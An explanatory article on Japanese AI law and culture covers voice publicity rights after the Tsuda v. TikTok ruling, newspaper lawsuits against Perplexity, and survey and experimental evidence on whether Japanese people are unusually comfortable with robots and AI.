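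News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* reports that developers also say licensed cloning could let actors perform in languages they don't speak, such as English or Chinese. Some companies offer free synthetic voices to people who have lost their own through illness. To make misuse harder, some apps create a voice only after the speaker has recorded set sentences.

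Amateur creators matter too. Takanori Fujita of the Tokyo Foundation, a think tank, argues in *生成AIによる創作で「文化」が変わる* ("Creation with generative AI changes 'culture'", 2026) that the debate focuses too much on cheap replacements for professional work. People can now turn memories, fantasies and lives they never led into stories or pictures for themselves or a few others. Most of this work would never have been commissioned from a professional. But this doesn't answer the complaint about consent, because the tools still depend on other people's work.

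To justify open training rules, the government argues that copying for analysis doesn't replace a sale, since nobody reads or watches the copy. Developers would also find it practically impossible to get permission from every owner of billions of images and texts. Officials worry that Japan is behind other countries in using AI, and in the Cabinet Office's 2026 intellectual property programme they describe the technology as a basis for faster research, business and creative work.

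The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA), which represents companies, supports this approach. JIPA (2026) told the government that guidelines and technical measures suit a fast-changing technology better than rigid legislation, and that demands for openness about training data must be balanced against trade secrets. But creators need some of that information, because an illustrator can hardly negotiate a licence for her pictures if she can't find out whether a company used them.

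### From the Justice Ministry's panel to the Tsuda ruling

Copyright is of little use to someone whose voice has been imitated. It can protect a script or a recorded performance, but not the voice itself, because a voice is not a work. Until recently, it was also unclear whether the right of publicity covered voices, because no Japanese court had ruled on the question.

The Justice Ministry set up an expert panel on 24 April 2026 to make the law more predictable. According to the ministry's paper establishing the panel, judges had developed the relevant rights case by case, so it was unclear when an AI imitation would infringe them. The panel broadly approved a draft on 27 July, and the ministry published the final report on 7 August as guidance for lawyers, rights holders and businesses, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026).

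The panel treated voices like portraits, starting from a 2012 Supreme Court decision about photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady. The court held that using a likeness infringes the right of publicity when the purpose is solely to exploit its power to attract customers. It named three typical cases: selling the likeness as something to be enjoyed in itself, attaching it to goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising.

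An AI cover song that earns advertising income would usually fall into the first category, according to the ministry's overview of the report, *取りまとめ報告書【概要資料】* (2026). To decide whether the voice is that of a particular singer or actor, a court would consider how similar it sounds, along with the title, pictures and description. A title such as "AI singer X performs this song" would count against the uploader. Human impressionists attract an audience with their own voice and skill, so they are generally safe unless listeners mistake them for the original.

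Someone who posts an imitation for fun may still be liable. Everyone, famous or not, has a separate right not to have their voice used without good reason, which protects dignity and peace of mind. The panel thought a fake recording of an actor reading obscene text would very probably violate this right, even if the uploader made no money. But the Japan Actors Union warned its members in a guide to the draft (2026) that using a voice without permission isn't always illegal. Courts weigh purpose, context, profit and the seriousness of the harm.

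For developers, the panel distinguished between general tools and tools built to copy particular people. Offering a voice generator doesn't in itself infringe the right of publicity, but selling one by advertising how easily it imitates a named star probably does. Panel members could not agree on whether training a model to produce a specific actor's voice is itself an infringement, but they agreed that a court could order preventive steps where such a model was likely to lead to one. Actors care most about whether they can stop the copying before any imitation appears, and the panel left that question open.

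Kenjiro Tsuda, the deep-voiced actor who plays Kento Nanami in the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*, sued TikTok in the Tokyo District Court in November 2025. Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* (2026) reports that he complained of at least 188 videos, posted between July 2024 and September 2025, whose narrator sounded like him. The anonymous account, called "Nanami", told urban legends and trivia. It had more than 200,000 followers and earned thousands of dollars a month.

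Tsuda asked for the videos to be deleted, citing his right of publicity and the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which among other things bars businesses from passing off their goods as someone else's. TikTok replied that the narrator had a "generic male voice" and that the uploader claimed to have trained the AI on a friend's voice (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*).

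On 30 September 2026 the court accepted that a voice can have publicity rights. Presiding judge Aya Takahashi compared a voice to a portrait, as a symbol of individual personality, and said that unauthorised use plainly aimed at exploiting the appeal of Tsuda's voice was an infringement, according to Associated Press' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). But the court dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion because the account had already closed.

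The ruling gives well-known actors a much better basis for demanding that platforms take down commercial imitations, but it is a limited precedent. A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the judges could have dismissed this claim without deciding whether voices are protected. Tsuda won no money, since he had sued the platform over deletion, and he would have to identify the uploader before he could get damages from them. The ruling also didn't settle whether training on a voice is lawful. Reports in the following days mentioned no appeal, and TikTok had little reason to file one because it had won.

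It is less clear how far the right protects actors whom the public doesn't know. The Justice Ministry's panel took the fairly generous view that fame within a particular field is enough, and that commercial use of a voice is often itself evidence that the voice attracts customers. But industry groups warned at an economy ministry hearing on 11 September that the test could leave most voice actors unprotected, according to Branc's *生成AIによる「声・肖像」の無断利用、現行法の限界について議論* ("Debate on the limits of current law over unauthorised AI use of voices and likenesses", 2026).

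### Paying creators and changing the law

The government has promised to address pay as well as voices. It adopted its 2026 intellectual property programme on 12 June and says it wants to protect and pay creators without restricting AI development, according to S. Horowitz's *Japan’s Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026*. Its motive is partly financial. It wants to raise overseas earnings from Japanese anime, games and other content from 6.1 trillion yen in 2024 to 20 trillion yen by 2033, according to the official outline, 知的財産戦略本部's *「知的財産推進計画2026」（概要）* (2026).

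Officials promised to encourage arrangements that return money to creators, but the outline sets no rate and creates no right to payment. They also promised guidance on voices, which the Justice Ministry has since published, and said they would keep discussing whether stronger protection for voices requires legislation, including a change to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. They also planned a code of conduct on transparency for AI companies.

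The government has since adopted that code, which urges companies to disclose how they collect training data. It also covers foreign companies that offer AI services in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). But it isn't legally binding, and many people doubt it will achieve much, according to Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026). Like the AI Promotion Act, it relies on companies to cooperate.

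None of this had produced a statute on voices by the end of September 2026. *Japan government panel maps AI voice, likeness disputes under existing civil law* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that the Justice Ministry's draft concluded that existing law could handle many of the disputes. Performers' groups disagree, and at the September hearing they asked for binding rules. One submission put the economic loss from imitations on social media at 2 billion to 4.5 billion yen. That estimate comes from a party to the dispute and depends on how many viewers would otherwise have paid for the real performer.

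The existing Unfair Competition Prevention Act mainly protects a voice that customers recognise as a sign of where a product comes from, so it often wouldn't cover a celebrity's voice used in someone else's advertisement. But an agency can sometimes sue under the Act in its own name, so the actor doesn't have to fight a platform or a fan alone. Under the right of publicity, the actor normally has to bring the claim, and the panel could not agree on whether actors can transfer that right to an agency.

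### Newspapers and AI search

Newspaper publishers have a similar complaint about AI search services, which answer questions with summaries, so readers may never visit the original articles. In August 2025 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued the American company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court for about 2.17 billion yen, alleging that it had copied some 120,000 articles in five months. The *Nikkei* and the *Asahi Shimbun* sued later that month and sought 2.2 billion yen each. Both cases were undecided at the end of 2025.

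These suits concern the answers AI services give as well as training. Copyright law lets search services show small extracts, but a detailed answer may reproduce too much of an article to qualify. The *Nikkei* and the *Asahi* also accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated programs which pages not to copy. The file is only a request, but the Agency for Cultural Affairs has suggested that ignoring it may count as unreasonable harm where the publisher evidently plans to sell its articles as a database for analysis. In the June 2026 programme, the government promised to examine how AI summary services should treat such files and whether their programs should identify themselves, but it did not legally require the services to obey the files or the programs to identify themselves.

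## Is Japan unusually comfortable with robots and AI, as the media often say?

Many journalists, engineers and executives say Japan loves robots, and some now say the same of AI. Comparative studies give this view limited support. People in Japan are more likely than Europeans and Americans to say that objects can have souls, but most surveys don't find that they clearly like robots more. Studies of how people treat machines in experiments and how they feel about talking to chatbots show stronger signs of a difference, but there are only a few of them.

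### The case for a robot-loving Japan

In Shinto, Japan's native religion, spirits can inhabit rocks, trees and tools, and many writers find a similar outlook in Japanese Buddhism. According to the animism thesis, people who grow up with these ideas see no sharp boundary between humans and other things, so a machine that seems alive doesn't disturb them. Christians, on this account, find such machines threatening because they believe only humans have souls.

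In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots", 2021), Makoto Kureha, a critic of the thesis, traces it to a 1973 lecture by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao. Umesao argued that as nature disappeared, the gods were moving into buildings and machines. As evidence, he described people hanging New Year decorations on their cars and offering rice cakes to their telephones and televisions.

Joi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur and then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave a fuller version in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018). He contrasted Shinto with the Western belief that humans are special and may own everything else. He also suggested that societies which once practised slavery on an industrial scale fear an uprising by the oppressed and may have transferred that fear to robots.

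Some well-known events fit the image of Japan as unusually comfortable with robots. In 2018 a priest at a rural Buddhist temple held a memorial service for 109 robot dogs before about fifty onlookers, as White and Katsuno describe in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*. The city of Nanto gave Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, its own entry in the family register, Japan's official record of households.

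A second explanation is fiction. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot boy, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy, while American audiences know the Terminator. According to Anime News Network (2014), the robotics researcher Heather Knight drew this contrast in a report for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and thought the difference had partly religious origins.

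The third argument, which is practical rather than cultural, is that machines look more like help than competition in an ageing country short of workers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argues that using technology to cope with these pressures could make Japan a leader in global markets. Japan Today's *Japan becomes a testing ground for AI employees* reports that companies have started testing autonomous "AI employees" in response to the same pressures.

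Mickey Mikitani, the founder of the internet company Rakuten, argued in the Taipei Times in January 2026 that Japan was markedly optimistic about AI, partly because of its long history of working with machines. He cited an Ipsos survey in which a quarter of Japanese respondents felt anxious about AI's effect on their lives, the lowest share of 32 countries. But Ipsos has also found unusually little excitement about AI in Japan, so low anxiety alone doesn't show that people are optimistic. Mikitani also has a commercial interest in AI, since Rakuten develops language models.

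### What the critics say

Jay Allen, a writer living in Tokyo, objects to any explanation of Japanese behaviour based on ancient religion. In *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, Allen (2026) points out that AI is popular in the United States too, but nobody explains this by Puritan ideas of good and evil. He finds the theory Orientalist, meaning that it treats an Asian people as exotic and mysterious. The complaint about a double standard is fair, but the theory could still be true even if people apply it unfairly.

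Kureha goes further and distinguishes believing that an object has a soul from being friendly towards it, which supporters of the thesis usually treat as the same attitude. Surveys give some support to the claim about belief, since they have found Japanese students more likely than European and American students to agree that things can have souls. But friendliness doesn't follow from that belief. Someone who hits a faulty television is treating it as a living thing, but not kindly. In one study, children abused a robot even though they saw it as more like a human than a machine. Japanese folklore also includes tools that acquire spirits after long use and then curse people.

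He also doubts that Japanese people have a tradition of living in harmony with nature that they could extend to machines. Historians have found that people in Japan cut down forests on a large scale long before industrialisation, and that the shogunate and villages later protected the forests for practical reasons.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that the Japanese state and companies promoted the idea of a nation at ease with robots, along with conservative ideas about family and nationality. According to Kureha, she notes that Paro's register entry named its Japanese inventor as its father, while foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades can't have a register of their own unless they naturalise. She also links enthusiasm for robots to reluctance to admit immigrant workers. Gygi similarly argues in *Robot Companions* that academic writing about animism repeats the government's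 branding of Japan as a robot kingdom.

Enthusiasm for robots has also exceeded their usefulness. The anthropologist James Wright studied robots in a Japanese nursing home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) and found that they often created work for the staff, who had to move, clean and supervise them. Care workers soon stopped using a lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Wright's fieldwork shows that a welcoming culture, if Japan has one, wasn't enough to make earlier care robots succeed, though it can't show how newer ones would perform.

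These criticisms weaken the practical argument less than the religious one. Japanese factories adopted robots in the 1980s with little protest, which people often attribute to workers' habit of giving the machines names. Kureha mentions that lifetime employment may be a simpler explanation, because it gave workers less reason to fear losing their jobs to robots. If so, people may be less welcoming now that fewer of them have that security.

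### Attitudes to robots

The most common measure in this research is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire of 14 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. The statements cover interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions when interacting with them. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) used the scale with 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants, and found the Japanese significantly more worried about robots' effect on society. The groups were small, and the Chinese participants lived in the Netherlands.

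*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries. It recruited about half through universities and half through online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

| Average score (higher = more negative) | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions | Social influence, without Aibo communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
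| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 2.40 |
| United Kingdom | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 3.06 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 3.25 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 2.71 |
| Mexico (21 people) | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 | 3.47 |

Japanese respondents were less negative than Germans and Chinese about interacting with robots, but they had the highest score on emotions. Americans were the least negative about both interaction and social influence. Researchers sometimes oversimplify Japan's mixed results by citing this study as showing that the Japanese are among the most negative about robots.

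The result on social influence depends on the Aibo fans, who made up 60% of the Japanese sample but 38% of the German one. Japan is the third least negative country when they are included and the third most negative when they are excluded. The last column is a reconstruction because the labels in the published breakdown are out of order, but its figures match the national averages once assigned to the right countries and groups. Neither ranking shows that Japanese people love robots, and samples from universities and fan communities can't represent whole countries.

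Later studies are just as mixed. Kureha's review includes one in which Japanese and European students were equally positive about robots, and another in which Japanese students had weaker impressions of robots, both good and bad, than Americans and South Koreans. People in Japan give similarly muted answers about AI. Japanese respondents seem to mind humanoid robots less than Europeans do, but in another survey Americans felt more at ease with them than the Japanese did.

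Two studies, one comparing Japan with the United States and the other with the Netherlands, asked people about robots and also measured their automatic associations by how quickly they sorted words and pictures. In both, Japanese participants gave more favourable answers on the questionnaire, but the automatic test showed no such difference. They may feel they ought to be positive about robots, perhaps because the image of Japan as a robot-loving country is so familiar to them. Psychologists dispute how much these automatic tests reveal.

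The most recent comparison, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), showed an online sample a picture of an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre long. The results cover the 176 Germans and 169 Japanese who passed attention checks. Asked whether they would accept such robots in their city, Germans averaged 5.74 out of 7 and Japanese respondents 5.44. The Japanese also felt more physical threat (3.27 compared with 2.52) and more fear (2.77 compared with 2.21).

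The difference in acceptance is small and only just statistically significant, while the differences in fear and threat are clearer. Even these may partly reflect a tendency among Japanese respondents to choose moderate answers, because their averages were nearer the middle of the scale for both acceptance and threat. Both groups would mostly accept the robot. Contrary to the stereotype, the Japanese respondents also had slightly less experience with robots than the Germans.

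### Does animism affect attitudes to AI?

Comparing countries can't show that religion causes the differences between them. A better test is whether people with animistic beliefs are more positive about AI than others in the same country. Researchers tried this in 2020 with an online questionnaire completed by 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden. They adapted the robot scale to AI and asked respondents which things, including cats, mountains and mobile phones, they considered alive.

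In Japan, 44% believed that natural phenomena or manufactured objects have life, compared with 26% in Sweden. But this belief was almost unrelated to attitudes to AI. Japanese people who held it were very slightly more negative about concrete uses of AI and very slightly less negative about emotional relationships with it (both correlations were about 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match). In Sweden the researchers found no significant link.

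People's views of AI had no clear relation to whether they thought popular culture portrayed it positively or negatively. Japanese respondents were given a list of films and series that included *Astro Boy*, *Doraemon* and *Ghost in the Shell*, and asked which they had seen and thought relevant to their impression of AI. On average, they picked only 0.3 of these three. In both countries, worry about losing work to AI was much more strongly linked to negative attitudes.

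The samples were far from representative. Many of the Japanese respondents were recruited through AI research and education networks, and the typical respondent was between 18 and 25. Still, if animism were a major reason for accepting AI, the link should have been clearer among 1,818 people. A wider study also provides evidence against a religious explanation. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of believing that AI is good for humanity.

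Results for robots don't necessarily apply to chatbots, which have no body. When researchers asked adults in Japan, China and the United States how they would feel about a hypothetical conversation with a chatbot, the Japanese and Chinese participants were more positive than the Americans. The difference was associated with a stronger tendency to see human qualities in technology. This is some of the best evidence for a cultural explanation, although seeing human qualities in a chatbot doesn't require belief in Shinto spirits.

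Comfort also depends on what the AI is used for, which a single national measure would hide. In a comparison of Japan, the United States and Germany, Japanese people tended to be more concerned about AI that fights crime, while Americans and Germans were more concerned about AI in entertainment, according to Lab Manager's *A New Way to See How People Feel about Artificial Intelligence*.

### How people treat machines

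People may behave differently from how they answer questionnaires. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had participants play two economic games with either a human or an artificial agent. In each game, a player could choose an outcome that was good for both sides or take advantage of a partner who cooperated. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both.

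The researchers attribute this to a difference in guilt. According to *Philosophy*, a summary from Karpus's university, LMU Munich, Westerners feel remorse when they exploit a person but not a machine, whereas people in Japan feel equally guilty about both. Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might therefore become common in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin, London or New York.

The experiment is the strongest evidence that Japanese people treat machines differently, because it measured choices. But the taxi forecast goes well beyond what the experiment showed. Whether a city gets driverless taxis depends heavily on regulators, costs and safety, and people can treat machines fairly without wanting more of them around. The result also conflicts with an earlier experiment in Japan and the United States, in which participants generally cooperated less with machines than with humans.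 In both countries, a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity reduced the difference. Until researchers explain why the two results differ, it is too early to say that people in Japan don't exploit machines.

### AI as a friend

According to Allen, many people in Japan call ChatGPT "Chappy", and the journalist Akira Ikegami believes no other country has such a cute nickname for it. Some Japanese commentators trace this familiarity to Astro Boy and Doraemon. But Japanese speakers routinely shorten long foreign names, and English speakers also shorten "ChatGPT", usually to "Chat". Allen also cites a Japanese student who had reservations about the nickname and told her father to stop giving her pictures to AI.

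Surveys suggest that only a minority think of AI as a companion. In the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 10.9% of respondents considered generative AI a friend, while the largest group called it a machine or tool, according to News On Japan's *Generative AI Usage in Japan More Than Doubles to 58.8%*. In Jiji Press's June 2026 interviews, 24.9% of adults expected more advanced AI to replace their friends and family, and 65.1% did not.

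Jiji asked respondents for a prediction, so the 24.9% includes people who dread the idea as well as any who like it. The share was about 30% in every age group from 18 to 59, even though people in their fifties were about half as likely to use generative AI as those under 30. Expecting AI to replace friends therefore seems to have little to do with using it. Only 12.8% of users, or about 4% of all respondents, confided worries or complaints about love and work to AI.

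These figures would show something distinctive about Japan only if they were lower elsewhere. In the closest comparison, Ipsos's question about asking AI for advice, Japanese users matched the international average, while Americans stood out for asking less often. Yet even in the United States, about a third of teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, according to a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media. That figure isn't directly comparable with Japan's 10.9%, because the survey covered a younger age group and asked a broader question than whether AI is a friend. But it does show that people can use AI for companionship without a Shinto background.

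### How the media tell the story

Japanese news reports about AI often present the country as falling behind. Japan Today's *Japan ranks lowest among 6 nations in survey on expectations of AI* covers a survey by the consultancy PwC, in which only 9% of companies in Japan said that generative AI had exceeded their expectations. Robots appear in this coverage as a way to catch up. News On Japan's *Japan Bets on Physical AI* (2026) describes companies that hope to use their manufacturing skill to compete with faster rivals in the United States and China. Its main example is a humanoid robot whose hardware currently comes from a Chinese manufacturer.

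Misinformation and copying are other regular themes. According to Unseen Japan, the site Allen writes for, the *Asahi Shimbun* reported in 2023 that a web outlet had retracted 49 articles that generative AI had written by copying other sources. The *Asahi* and two other large papers have a direct interest in such stories because they are suing an AI search company over their own articles, though that doesn't make the reporting wrong.

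It is harder to tell how much attention Japanese media give to extreme risks, such as humans losing control of AI. In July 2026, News On Japan, which summarises Japanese television reports in English, listed recent AI stories about a factory research centre, companies hiring fewer graduates, a technology fair and arrests over celebrity deepfake fraud, but none about loss of control. This was one site's selection, and only a systematic count of newspaper articles and broadcasts would show whether Japanese media cover the subject less than foreign media do. Ito thought in 2018 that powerful people in the West were driving public discussion there with their fears of robots ruling humans.

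Foreign coverage more often focuses on what makes Japan different. In December 2005 *The Economist* wrote that "most Japanese view robots as friendly and benign" and attributed this to religion and popular culture (cited in the blog post *Robots and Japan*, 2006). A 2025 commentary in the *Taipei Times* described Japan as a pioneer of AI research that had then fallen behind, producing no foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) between 2019 and 2023, compared with 182 from the United States. Fitzpatrick accepts that Japan fell behind but argues that this may have left it better placed to decide what technology is for (*In Praise Of Japan's Failure To Keep Up*, 2026).

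Foreign readers may thus read both that Japan has a special affinity with intelligent machines and that it has been slow to adopt them. Both could be true, since one claim is about feelings and the other is about products and use. But there is much better evidence that adoption was slow, at least until recently, than that the affinity exists.
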